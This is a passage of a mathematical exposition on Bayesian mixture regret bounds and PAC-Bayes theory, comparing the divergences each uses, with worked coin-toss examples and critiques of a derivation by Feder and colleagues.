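KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its components. Every component of M₀ is in Θ0 and has a divergence of at most nε². The last term is then at most nε² too. Dividing by n gives the regret per outcome,

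(1/n) KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) ≤ ε² + (1/n) ln(1/π(Θ0)).

This is true for every ε², so we can choose the value that makes the regret bound smallest. A small ε² keeps the first term low but shrinks Θ0 and its prior mass.

In their introduction, Feder and colleagues write the bound without the factor 1/n. This is correct only if the regret and the tolerance are both totals for the whole sequence, but their main derivation defines both as averages per outcome. They also take logarithms to base 2, so the result is in bits. One bit is 0.693 of the natural units used here.

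For a coin with true bias 0.8, a uniform prior on biases from 0 to 1, and 1,000 tosses, the bound is smallest when the tolerance ε² is 0.0005. Θ0 then covers biases within about 0.013 of the truth and has prior mass 0.025, so the total regret is at most 0.5 + 3.68 = 4.18. The exact expected regret, which can be calculated for this simple class, is 2.95.

The argument does not require θ0 to be the true model. Feder and colleagues sketch a version for data from a distribution P₀ outside the class, which they call the agnostic case. Here θ0 is the hypothesis closest to P₀ in KL divergence, and Θ0 contains the hypotheses whose expected log loss under P₀ exceeds that of θ0 by at most ε². The proof follows the same steps, but uses Jensen's inequality for −ln instead of the convexity of KL. The regret is now relative to the best hypothesis, which may itself predict badly. Their 2025 text leaves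 the full derivation and its consequences to future work. By November 2025 the work had been retitled *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (Feder, 2025) and was presented mainly as an alternative to the classical theory, where the goal is one regret bound that covers every model in a small class. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) treats the worst case over a set of possible true distributions larger than the hypothesis class, and the best forecaster in that setting is a mixture over the larger set.

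### From prior mass to a count of parameters

The bound is only useful if someone can estimate π(Θ0). For smooth models, Feder and colleagues do so with the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the parameters. It is defined as

I_n(θ) = E_θ[(∇ ln P_θ(xⁿ))(∇ ln P_θ(xⁿ))ᵀ],

where ∇ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters. Near the truth,

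KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖P_θⁿ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ I_n(θ0) (θ − θ0).

The eigenvectors of the matrix are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue λ_i measures how quickly predictions change along its direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, moving in its direction does not change the predictions, to this order of approximation. For one toss of a coin with bias 0.8, the matrix is the single number 1/(0.8 × 0.2) = 6.25.

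Under this approximation Θ0 is an ellipsoid. It extends a distance √(2nε²/λ_i) from θ0 along the i-th direction, so it is narrow where predictions are sensitive and long where they are not. Let the prior be uniform over a ball of radius R around θ0 in d dimensions. In directions where the ellipsoid reaches the edge of the ball, the learner does not have to locate the parameter at all, and these directions add nothing to the bound. Call the number of remaining directions k. Feder and colleagues call this the effective number of parameters. Cutting the long axes down to R leaves a smaller ellipsoid that lies inside both Θ0 and the ball, so

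π(Θ0) ≥ ∏ √(2nε²/λ_i) / R,

where the product runs over the k sensitive directions. Put this into the bound and differentiate with respect to ε². The minimum is at ε² = k/(2n), and the total regret is at most

½ [k − k ln k + Σ ln(R²λ_i)].

For independent data, each λ_i is n times its value for a single outcome, so the sum contains k ln n and the regret grows like (k/2) ln n. Intuitively, because ε² is proportional to 1/n, a learner has to fix each effective parameter only to within about 1/√n. That leaves about √n distinguishable values for each parameter, and specifying one of them takes about ½ ln n nats.

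For k = 50 and n = 10,000, this leading term is 230, or 0.023 per outcome. The bound also grows with the total number of parameters, d. If each parameter ranges from −a to a, a ball containing every possible parameter vector has squared radius R² = a²d, which adds (k/2) ln d to the bound. For a million parameters, this is another 345. Feder and colleagues compare this term, up to a factor of one half, with the information needed to specify which k of the d parameters matter.

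In at least one case the extra term is only a by-product of the proof. Suppose that d − k of the parameters have no effect on any prediction and the prior is uniform on the cube. These parameters then integrate out, leaving an ordinary mixture over k parameters, whose regret does not depend on d. The smaller ellipsoid in the proof greatly understates the prior mass, so the bound is valid but too high, and a large network with few effective parameters can have a greater advantage than the formula suggests.

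Other steps in the derivation are heuristic. The quadratic approximation is reliable near θ0, but the argument uses it out to the edge of the ball in the insensitive directions. The proof also centres the ball on θ0, which requires knowing the truth. The calculation ignores any other parameter settings that give the same predictions as θ0. This is safe because counting them would only increase π(Θ0).

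Whether k is much smaller than d depends on the model and the data. In linear regression the matrix depends on the inputs and not on θ, so every hypothesis is about equally hard to learn. For neural networks, Feder and colleagues cite earlier measurements that found many eigenvalues at or near zero. They also trained a network with 7,154 parameters on 10,000 examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and estimated the eigenvalues from the gradients. The eigenvalues dropped quickly with the real data but hardly at all with random labels or random images. This fits the idea that learnable patterns use few effective parameters, but the shape of the curve is not enough to determine k, which also depends on R.

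### The classical results

Jorma Rissanen showed in 1984 that the smallest regret attainable for a model with d free parameters is (d/2) ln n, to leading order. In *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (1990), Clarke and Barron found that the divergence of a Bayesian mixture over d parameters from the true distribution approaches (d/2) ln n plus a constant. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) still gives this rate, divided by n, as the standard benchmark for smooth families.

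Lattimore and Hutter write out an upper bound with the constant included:

KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) ≤ ln(1/π(θ0)) + (d/2) ln(n/6.28) + ½ ln det J + a term that vanishes as n grows.

Here π(θ0) is the prior density at the truth, J is the Fisher information per outcome, and 6.28 is twice the circle constant. For the coin with a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses, the formula gives 3.45, which is between the exact value of 2.95 and the value of 4.18 obtained from Θ0.

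Their informal explanation of the formula is already a version of the Θ0 argument. They restrict the mixture to a small cube around θ0 with sides of 1/√n, where the hypotheses are hard to distinguish from n observations. The cube's volume is n^(−d/2), so its prior mass is about π(θ0)n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that mass gives the first term and the (d/2) ln n term. Feder and colleagues keep the prior mass itself instead of using this approximation. The older formula becomes accurate only when n is large and d stays fixed, the opposite of the situation with large neural networks. It is also meaningless if J has a zero eigenvalue, because ln det J is then minus infinity. Lattimore and Hutter have a separate theorem for that case.

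Their main contribution is to drop the assumption of independent outcomes. In a Markov chain, each outcome depends on the one before. A chain with N possible states has N(N − 1) free parameters, and the regret again grows as half that number times ln n. They also bound the regret on the sequence that actually occurs, as well as the average regret. This adds a constant of ln 2 + √(2d) and a random term whose average size goes to zero.

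### Logistic regression without approximations

Kakade and Ng obtain a similar rate for logistic regression with no appeal to large samples or to a true model. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of d input features by weighting the features, adding them up and turning the sum into a probability. The prior on the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ν², and each input vector has length at most one. For every sequence of inputs and labels and every weight vector θ, the mixture's total loss is at most

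(total loss of θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) ln(1 + cnν²/d).

The constant c limits the curvature of the loss. Kakade and Ng use c = 1 for logistic regression, although 1/4 is enough.

The proof applies their general inequality with ρ a narrow Gaussian around θ, with variance s². This spread raises the average loss by at most cs²/2 per example, because the first-order changes cancel and only the curvature contributes. The divergence KL(ρ‖π) has the same Gaussian form as earlier and grows as s² shrinks. The best trade-off between these two effects is s² = dν²/(d + cnν²), which gives the bound. For ten features, 10,000 examples, ν² = 1, ‖θ‖² = 10 and c = 1/4, the total excess loss is at most 5 + 27.6 = 32.6, or about 0.003 per example.

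The bound counts all d parameters, including any that hardly affect the predictions, and adds a penalty that depends on the squared length of θ. Shamir (2020), in *Logistic Regression Regret*, points out that this penalty can outweigh the logarithmic term if the best weights are large. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) extends the same argument into a general method for bounding regret under other priors, with one term that depends on θ and another that depends on the number of examples.

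Shamir also proves lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. When d is small relative to n, these bounds grow like (d/2) ln n too, so no algorithm can improve the leading term. With many features, the regret depends on how the weights are restricted. If the sum of their absolute values is limited, a Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior over a finite grid of weight vectors can achieve regret that grows more slowly than d.

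The regret bound also depends on averaging predictions over the posterior. Kakade and Ng analyze a forecaster that instead predicts at each step with the single most probable weight vector under the posterior, which takes far less computation. For logistic regression with ν ≤ 0.5, they can guarantee only that this method's loss is at most four times that of the best θ, plus a penalty. For linear regression with squared loss, they construct a sequence on which the gap between this method's loss and that of the best θ grows in proportion to n.

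### One prediction after training

Online regret counts every prediction, including the early ones made with almost no data. Someone who trains a model on n − 1 examples and then uses it cares more about the next prediction. Feder and colleagues call this the batch case. Its expected regret is the total online regret after n outcomes minus the total after n − 1. If the total were exactly (k/2) ln n plus a constant, the difference would be (k/2) ln(n/(n − 1)), or about k/(2n). For k = 50 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0025, about a ninth of the online average of 0.023 per outcome.

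As Feder and colleagues acknowledge, this is not a proof, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. The online result limits the average of the batch regrets over all sample sizes from 1 to n, but a particular prediction can be much worse than that average. For example, if the second half of a sequence is independent of the first, the earlier data don't help with the first prediction in the second half.

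A direct bound comes from repeating the Θ0 argument with the Bayes posterior in place of the prior. Θ0 now contains the hypotheses whose forecasts for the next outcome are within ε² of the true model's, and

expected batch regret ≤ ε² + E[ln(1/π(Θ0|xⁿ⁻¹))].

This bound has no factor of 1/n because there is only one prediction. The posterior mass near the truth has to be large, and the training data can bring it close to one. The bound therefore depends on the posterior, whereas the online bound depended only on the prior.

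A slightly tighter version of the bound replaces ε² with the posterior-weighted average divergence of the hypotheses in Θ0 from the truth. After the ten coin tosses, if Θ0 contains only the 0.8 coin, the limit on the excess loss for the next toss is ln(1/0.631) = 0.461. If Θ0 contains all three coins, its posterior mass is one, so the logarithmic term is zero and the limit is the average divergence, 0.073. The mixture's actual excess loss is 0.032.

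Feder and colleagues also take Θ0 to be the whole class when they derive the k/(2n) rate for independent data. They assume that only k eigenvalues matter and that Laplace's approximation holds, so the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that fits the training data best), with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by n − 1. The average divergence from the truth is then k/(2n).

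That calculation contains a mistake. A parameter drawn from the posterior differs from the true parameter because the posterior has some width and because the randomness of the training data shifts its centre away from the true value. Each of these contributes about k/(2n) to the average divergence, so the correct total is about k/n. Feder and colleagues rescale the Gaussian but not the error of its centre, which removes the second contribution.

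The stated rate is nevertheless right for the mixture in standard cases. For a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean, a flat prior and n − 1 observations give the mixture an expected regret of exactly ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or about 1/(2n), on the next observation. A single draw from the posterior has an expected regret of 1/(n − 1), about twice as much. The proof loses this factor of two because it uses the average divergence over the posterior, which is the excess loss of the Gibbs predictor, in place of the mixture's regret.

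Laplace's approximation is a bigger concern than the factor of two. It assumes the posterior has one well-defined peak, but many near-zero eigenvalues usually mean long, curved valleys instead. Feder and colleagues obtain the same k/(2n) for supervised learning (predicting a label from an input), but their proof takes the same steps, including the slip. Constructing the mixture doesn't require knowing the distribution of the inputs, though the value of k depends on that distribution.

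## Which divergence appears where

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and the prior π on its bias is uniform on [0, 1]. The Bayesian mixture's total log loss on these tosses is 63.26. The best single bias in hindsight, 0.7, has a total loss of 61.09, so the mixture's regret against it is 2.17. The divergence of the Bayes posterior from the prior makes up 1.68 of that regret. Feder and colleagues associate this divergence with PAC-Bayes and contrast it with their own bound.

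### One identity behind both theories

Kakade and Ng's formula explains this. In it, the mixture's total loss equals the average loss under any ρ plus KL(ρ‖π), minus a divergence that is zero only when ρ is the Bayes posterior. Therefore

−ln M(xⁿ) = min over ρ of { E_ρ[−ln P_θ(xⁿ)] + KL(ρ‖π) },

and the Bayes posterior attains the minimum. For the 100 tosses, four choices of ρ give these values:

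| ρ | Average total log loss | KL(ρ‖π) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, uniform from 0 to 1 | 100.00 | 0 | 100.00 |
| Uniform from 0.6 to 0.8 | 61.90 | 1.61 | 63.51 |
| Bayes posterior | 61.58 | 1.68 | 63.26 |
| All mass on 0.7 | 61.09 | infinite | infinite |

The remaining 0.49 of the 2.17 regret is the amount by which the posterior's average loss exceeds the loss of the best bias. In a smooth model with d parameters and plenty of data, this excess is about d/2, while KL(π(·|xⁿ)‖π) grows like (d/2) ln n. The divergence between posterior and prior therefore accounts for a larger share of the regret as the sequence gets longer.

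PAC-Bayes users minimise the same sum. Under log loss with η = 1, the part of the linear bound that depends on ρ is the expression in braces divided by n. With three coins and ten tosses, the minimum of this part was 0.703 per toss, which is the mixture's total log loss on those tosses (7.028) divided by ten.

In PAC-Bayes, the learner predicts with a hypothesis drawn from ρ. In a regret proof, the learner predicts with the mixture instead, and the mathematician chooses ρ to get a good bound. This choice can depend on θ0, which the learner does not know. For example, *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) uses a Gaussian ρ with its own mean and variance for each coefficient of the model, and the regret bound includes the divergence of each Gaussian from the prior.

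### One lemma, three bounds

Arindam Banerjee (2006), in *On Bayesian Bounds*, derived PAC-Bayes bounds and two kinds of online Bayesian bound from a single inequality, which he called the compression lemma. For any function φ of the hypothesis,

E_ρ[φ(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(φ(θ))].

This is the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof. The three bounds differ only in the choice of φ and the treatment of the last term.

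| Bound | φ(θ) | Work left to do on ln E_π[exp(φ(θ))] |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | n·kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)) | Bound its exponential moment, then apply Markov's inequality |
| Online, log loss | Minus the total log loss of θ | None, because it equals minus the mixture's total log loss |
| Online, losses between 0 and 1 | Minus the total loss of θ, times ln(1/β) | A short convexity argument |

In the last row, the learner draws a hypothesis at each step with probability proportional to its prior weight times β raised to the power of its past loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1. For every ρ and every sequence of losses, the learner's expected total loss is at most

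[ln(1/β) × (average total loss under ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)] / (1 − β).

With β = 1/2, this is 1.39 times the average loss under ρ plus twice the divergence.

Feder and colleagues attribute the difference between their divergence and that of PAC-Bayes to log loss. Banerjee's results count against this explanation, because KL(ρ‖π) appears in the online bounds for both log loss and any bounded loss. Log loss instead makes the last term of the lemma exactly equal to a quantity of interest, so nothing further needs proving.

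The lemma is also as tight as a general inequality of this form can be, because its two sides are equal when φ = ln(ρ/π). Banerjee concludes that any general improvement to the three bounds would have to come from the work in the last column. He also notes that McAllester found the PAC-Bayes theorem without using the earlier online results.

### The marginal likelihood inside a PAC-Bayes bound

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, follow the identity in the other direction. They start from Catoni's bound, use log loss, and insert the ρ that minimises it. That ρ is the Bayes posterior, and the empirical loss and the divergence then combine into −ln M(xⁿ). If the log loss always lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior's average risk is at most

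a + [(b − a)/(1 − exp(a − b))] × [1 − exp(a) (δ M(xⁿ))^(1/n)].

Only the marginal likelihood depends on the data here, and increasing it makes the bound smaller. For the three coins, a is 0.223 and b is 1.609. After the ten tosses, the bound is 1.22, while the true average risk is 0.573.

This gives a frequentist reason to choose between models by comparing marginal likelihoods, as Bayesians have long and often done. Bayesians argue that a needlessly flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and so gives less to the one that occurred. Germain and colleagues reach the same ranking without assuming that the truth was drawn from a prior. Their argument requires independent data and a limit on the loss, and comparing two models also requires splitting δ between them.

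*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the idea to Gibbs posteriors in general. Most PAC-Bayes bounds list the empirical risk and the divergence separately, but this paper merges them into one integral over the parameters that resembles a marginal likelihood. A bound can therefore depend on KL(ρ‖π), the divergence between posterior and prior, even though that term no longer appears in the formula.

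Matching Bayes' rule requires η = 1, and at that value the term ηC²/8 in the linear bound does not shrink with n. For the three coins, it is 0.324 after any number of tosses. The version with the marginal likelihood has a similar problem, since it approaches 0.67 as the tosses accumulate, while the risk approaches 0.50. Germain and colleagues point out that a linear bound does converge if η shrinks like 1/√n, but its minimiser is then flatter than the Bayes posterior.

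*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) puts the two penalties side by side. Written per example, the log marginal likelihood has a penalty of KL(π(·|S)‖π)/n, which is 0.017 for the 100 tosses. An early form of McAllester's bound has

√[(KL(π(·|S)‖π) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)],

which is 0.24 for δ = 0.05. Both penalties contain the same divergence. The second is larger because it has to cover the risk of an unrepresentative sample, whereas the marginal likelihood only measures how well the mixture predicted tosses that have already happened.

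### Prior mass is also a divergence

The penalty in the online bound of Feder and colleagues, ln(1/π(Θ0)), equals KL(ρ‖π) when ρ is the prior restricted to Θ0, although the bound does not show the KL term explicitly. For example, in the second row of the table for the 100 tosses, the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 has prior mass 0.2, so the penalty is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61.

Their whole online bound follows from the identity with this ρ. Subtract the true model's loss from both sides and average over data from P_θ0. The result is

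KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) ≤ E_ρ[KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖P_θⁿ)] + KL(ρ‖π),

for any ρ chosen without looking at the data. When ρ is the prior restricted to Θ0, the first term is at most nε² and the second is ln(1/π(Θ0)).

A set with a sharp edge is not the best choice of ρ. The right-hand side is smallest when ρ is proportional to π(θ) exp(−KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖P_θⁿ)), which gives

KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) ≤ −ln E_π[exp(−KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖P_θⁿ))].

For a coin with bias 0.8, a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses, this bound is 3.45 nats, compared with 4.18 for the bound with Θ0 and 2.95 for the exact regret. This bound exceeds the exact regret by half a nat because ρ must be a fixed distribution around θ0, while the posterior changes with the data.

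A PAC-Bayes bound can also take the form of a prior mass. Let A be the set of hypotheses whose empirical risk is within ε² of the lowest in the class. If ρ is the prior restricted to A, the sum that the user minimises is at most

(lowest empirical risk) + ε² + ln(1/π(A))/(ηn),

and the Gibbs posterior does at least as well. The penalty has the same form as in the mixture bound. The difference is that A contains hypotheses that fit the data well, so the user can identify it, whereas Θ0 contains hypotheses close to an unknown truth.

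### What "the true hypothesis and the posterior" can mean

The derivations of Feder and colleagues contain three quantities that could fit their phrase about the divergence between the true hypothesis and the posterior.

One is the divergence from the true model to the posterior's averaged forecast,

KL(P_θ0(·|S)‖M(·|S)).

The batch regret is the excess log loss of the mixture on the next outcome, with the mixture weighted by the posterior. It is a KL divergence because the loss is log loss. The bound limits this divergence, so it can't also be the penalty in the bound.

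Another is the posterior average of the divergence from the true model to each hypothesis,

E_π(·|S)[KL(P_θ0‖P_θ)].

This is the excess log loss of the Gibbs predictor. Feder and colleagues use this loss as an upper bound when Θ0 is the whole class.

The last is ln(1/π(Θ0|S)), the penalty in the batch bound. It fits the phrase best because it is a divergence between two distributions over parameters. If the posterior is restricted to Θ0 and renormalized, its divergence from the full posterior is ln(1/π(Θ0|S)). For a learner about to make a single prediction, the posterior is in effect the prior.

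The batch regret, the posterior average of the divergence, and the penalty can differ, so one cannot replace another. Suppose the coin that gave 70 heads in 100 tosses has a true bias of 0.65. The batch regret is 0.0049, and the posterior average of the divergence is 0.0102. The penalty depends on the chosen tolerance. With ε² = 0.01, the set Θ0 covers biases from 0.58 to 0.72 and has a posterior mass of 0.65, so the penalty is about 0.44. With ε² = 0.05, the penalty falls to about 0.02.

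Statisticians have long distinguished the batch regret from the posterior average. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) calls them the Bayes generalisation error and the Gibbs generalisation error, respectively. For smooth models, when the true distribution is in the class, the expansions in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) give a Bayes error of about d/(2n) and a Gibbs error of about d/n. The gap is half the posterior variance of ln P_θ(x), averaged over new outcomes x. Feder and colleagues lose the same factor of two between the errors when they calculate the k/(2n) rate.

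The posterior average also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, on the other side of the inequality. If the loss is log loss and the true model is in the class, then R(θ) − R(θ0) = KL(P_θ0‖P_θ). Averaging over ρ gives

E_ρ[R(θ)] = R(θ0) + E_ρ[KL(P_θ0‖P_θ)].

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the left side. When applied to the Bayes posterior, it therefore bounds the average divergence between the true model and the hypotheses in the posterior, apart from the constant R(θ0). Feder and colleagues use this average as an upper bound, which PAC-Bayes then bounds from above.

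The two can be chained. For the three coins after ten tosses, subtracting R(θ0) = 0.50 from the bound of 1.22 on the posterior's average risk gives an upper bound of 0.72 on the batch regret. This bound is valid but very loose, since the actual batch regret is 0.032 and the posterior average of the divergence is 0.073.

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) describes a related obstacle in weighting several models and averaging their forecasts. Because the forecasts are averaged, the relevant loss is the logarithm of an average, but standard PAC-Bayes bounds limit an average of logarithms. The logarithm is therefore in what the paper calls the "wrong" place, and a PAC-Bayes bound does not account for the benefit of averaging.

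### Averaging over possible truths

The divergence between posterior and prior is more closely related to the regret against the truth than the identity alone suggests. When θ is drawn from the prior and the data xⁿ from P_θ, the log ratio log[P_θ(xⁿ)/M(xⁿ)] equals log[π(θ|xⁿ)/π(θ)] by Bayes' rule.

The average of the logarithm over both draws can be worked out in two orders. Averaging over the data for a fixed θ gives KL(P_θⁿ‖Mⁿ), the expected regret when θ is true. Averaging over θ for fixed data gives KL(π(·|xⁿ)‖π). The order cannot change the final result, so

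E_π[KL(P_θⁿ‖Mⁿ)] = E_M[KL(π(·|xⁿ)‖π)],

where the average on the right is over data from the mixture. Both sides are the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which measures how much the data reveal about the parameter. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) states the same equation and interprets the right side as the prior's capacity to learn from observations.

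For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias and 100 tosses, the expected regret averaged over the prior is 1.90 nats, and so is the divergence of the posterior from the prior averaged over the possible toss sequences. The expected regret is about 1.6 if the coin is fair and 4.6 if it has two heads. The divergence is about 1.6 after an even split and 3.6 after 100 heads.

In smooth models with many observations, the expected regret against the truth is close to the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, even for one fixed truth. The posterior's width raises its average loss about d/2 above that of the best-fitting hypothesis, but the true hypothesis's loss is also about d/2 higher on average, so the two excesses cancel. For a coin with bias 0.8 and 1,000 tosses, the expected regret and the expected divergence are both 2.95.

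Sayantan Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, traces the interpretation of mutual information as expected learning to Dennis Lindley in 1956. He divides mutual information by ½ ln n, the amount that one ordinary parameter contributes in the long run, and calls the result the effective dimension. For the coin, it is 0.83 after 100 tosses and approaches 1 as the tosses accumulate. Feder and colleagues' effective number of parameters, k, has a similar purpose but describes the neighbourhood of one truth, whereas the effective dimension averages over the prior.

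*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) applies the same idea to a single prediction after training. It defines the minimum excess risk as the gap between the best loss a learner can reach from the data and the best loss for someone who knows the parameter. Under log loss, this is the mixture's batch regret averaged over the prior. For one fixed parameter, a particular batch prediction can be much worse than the online average, but this cannot happen on average over the prior if the data are independent draws given the parameter. In that case, the minimum excess risk never rises as n grows, so it is at most the mutual information divided by n, which is 0.019 for the hundredth toss of the coin.

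Xu and Raginsky warn against treating this as a PAC-Bayes result. In their setting, the parameter is drawn from the prior and the data from the model, whereas in PAC-Bayes the data come from an unknown source that may be unrelated to the prior. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly classes PAC-Bayes as a frequentist theory that requires no belief in the prior.

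Mutual information also appears, with a different meaning, in bounds on the generalisation gap. Hellström and colleagues describe bounds on the average gap that depend on the mutual information between the training data and the hypothesis the algorithm selects. This quantity measures how much the selected hypothesis depends on the sample. The data here come from one fixed source, whereas in the regret calculation the source varies according to the prior.

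### Both bounds on the same 100 tosses

We can also use the coin to compare how each theory uses the same posterior. The Seeger–Maurer bound covers squared loss but not log loss, which is unbounded here. If the Gibbs predictor draws a bias θ and forecasts θ as the probability of heads, its squared loss is (1 − θ)² on heads and θ² on tails.

The posterior's average empirical loss is 0.212. Of this, 0.210 is the loss of the best constant forecast, 0.7, and the rest comes from the posterior's spread. With δ = 0.05, Maurer's bound limits the binary divergence between 0.212 and the true risk to

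(1.68 + ln(1/0.05) + ln(2√100)) / 100 = (1.68 + 3.00 + 3.00) / 100 = 0.077.

The largest risk that satisfies this is 0.40. If the true bias is 0.65, the actual risk is 0.23.

Most of the gap between 0.21 and 0.40 comes from the two terms other than KL(ρ‖π), which are needed for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. They make up 78% of the numerator. If the posterior had not moved from the prior, KL(ρ‖π) would be zero and the bound would still be 0.37. More tosses of this coin would not change the proportions much, since KL(ρ‖π) and ln(2√n) both grow like ½ ln n. In a model with thousands of parameters, KL(ρ‖π) would usually be much larger than the other two terms.

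The regret calculation has no such terms. Its result of 2.17 nats, or 0.022 per toss, is exact for 100 outcomes that have already occurred, so there is no sampling error to allow for. It does not bound the loss on the next toss. The 0.022 would therefore not be comparable with the PAC-Bayes margin of 0.18 even if the loss functions were the same.

### How much of the contrast survives

The table lists the divergences in both theories. "Left" means the divergence is part of the quantity that the inequality bounds, and "right" means it is part of the bound.

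| Divergence | From | To | Side | Computable from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖π) | Learned distribution | Prior | Right, PAC-Bayes | Yes |
| kl(E_ρ[r(θ)]‖E_ρ[R(θ)]) | Empirical risk | True risk | Left, Seeger–Maurer | No, but the user can invert the bound |
| KL(P_θ0ⁿ‖Mⁿ) | True model, whole sequence | Mixture | Left, online regret | No |
| KL(P_θ0(·‖S)‖M(·‖S)) | True model, next outcome | Posterior's averaged forecast | Left, batch regret | No |
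| E_ρ[KL(P_θ0‖P_θ)] | True model | Each hypothesis, averaged | Right, batch regret with ρ the Bayes posterior; left, PAC-Bayes under log loss | No |
| ln(1/π(Θ0)) | Prior restricted to Θ0 | Prior | Right, online regret | Only for an assumed θ0 |
| ln(1/π(Θ0‖S)) | Posterior restricted to Θ0 | Posterior | Right, batch regret | Only for an assumed θ0 |

Feder and colleagues are right that standard PAC-Bayes bounds contain the divergence of the posterior from the prior, and that log loss brings in a divergence from the true model. The excess risk of a hypothesis equals KL(P_θ0‖P_θ) only under log loss. Under 0–1 loss, it is the difference between two error rates.

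Their description does not fit their first bound, which is ε² plus a penalty for the prior mass of Θ0 and contains no posterior. The divergence from the true model appears in the regret on the left and in the definition of Θ0, while the penalty on the right is a divergence from the prior, as in PAC-Bayes. The description fits their batch and supervised bounds better, because the posterior appears on the right in those bounds.

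The main difference is what each theory bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds the risk of a distribution the user chooses, and everything in the bound must be computable, so the penalty compares two distributions the user knows. A regret bound limits the excess loss relative to an unknown truth, so its penalty can include that truth. Germain and colleagues use log loss and still get a PAC-Bayes bound, one that contains the mixture's total loss, so the choice of log loss does not separate the two theories.

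## Choosing a prior for a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for any prior that does not depend on the data, so a poor choice loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Suppose a classifier chosen from 100 candidates has an error rate of 0.05 on 1,000 examples. Under a uniform prior, the Seeger–Maurer bound on its true error rate is 0.091 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The bound would be 0.082 if the prior probability of this classifier were one half, and 0.107 if it were one in a million.

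The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs or be used for prediction. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. *Prior choice in PAC Bayes* (McLatchie, 2025) likewise treats it as a tool for tightening the bound. In a Bayesian mixture, by contrast, the prior is part of the predictor.

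### The best prior averages over data sets

Suppose a learning rule turns each data set S into a distribution ρ_S, and let ρ̄ be the average of ρ_S over all the data sets the source could produce. Since ln(ρ_S/π) = ln(ρ_S/ρ̄) + ln(ρ̄/π), averaging gives

E_S[KL(ρ_S‖π)] = E_S[KL(ρ_S‖ρ̄)] + KL(ρ̄‖π).

The first term on the right does not involve the prior, and the second is zero only when π = ρ̄. The average posterior is therefore the prior that minimises the linear bound on average over data sets. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) credit this result to Langford and Avrim Blum and call ρ̄ the oracle prior. For bounds with the divergence under a square root, this prior minimises only an upper limit on the average bound.

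The first term is the mutual information between the training data and the hypothesis drawn from ρ_S. No fixed prior can bring the average divergence below it. For example, suppose a learner puts all its weight on whichever of the three coins best fits ten tosses of the 0.8 coin. It picks 0.8 in 87.9% of runs, 0.5 in 12.0% and 0.2 in 0.1%. With those frequencies as the prior, the average divergence is 0.374, compared with 1.099 for the uniform prior. But calculating the frequencies requires knowing that the true bias is 0.8.

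For neural networks, ρ is often a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the learned weights. The best centre for a Gaussian prior is then the average of the learned weights over data sets. The remaining divergence is the total variance of those weights divided by twice the prior's variance. A tight bound therefore needs either a training method whose final weights vary little between data sets or a prior that predicts those weights.

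### Centring the prior on the initial weights

The simplest prediction of the trained weights is the random weights from which training starts. These do not depend on the data, so a prior centred on them is valid, and the divergence penalises only the distance the weights move during training. In 2017 Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used such a prior to train a distribution over a network's weights by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. They obtained non-vacuous bounds, meaning better than a trivial guarantee, for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Alquier calls this result a milestone.

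Random weights contain no information about the task, however, so the bound is looser. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on the 60,000 MNIST training images with a prior of this kind. The network's test error was 0.092, and the bound was 0.316. The divergence was about 8,300 nats, or 0.138 per image.

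Training to minimize such a bound also keeps the weights close to the prior, which can raise the test error. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the divergence penalty in the training objective for a convolutional network, the test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, but the bound rose from 0.217 to 0.282.

### Training the prior on part of the data

The prior need not be independent of all the data. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out, it only has to be independent of the examples that enter the empirical risk. A user can therefore train a prior π₁ on n₁ examples and compute the bound on the other n − n₁. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), which traces the technique to Seeger, gives the resulting inequality:

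kl(E_ρ[r₂(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π₁) + ln(2√(n − n₁)/δ)) / (n − n₁),

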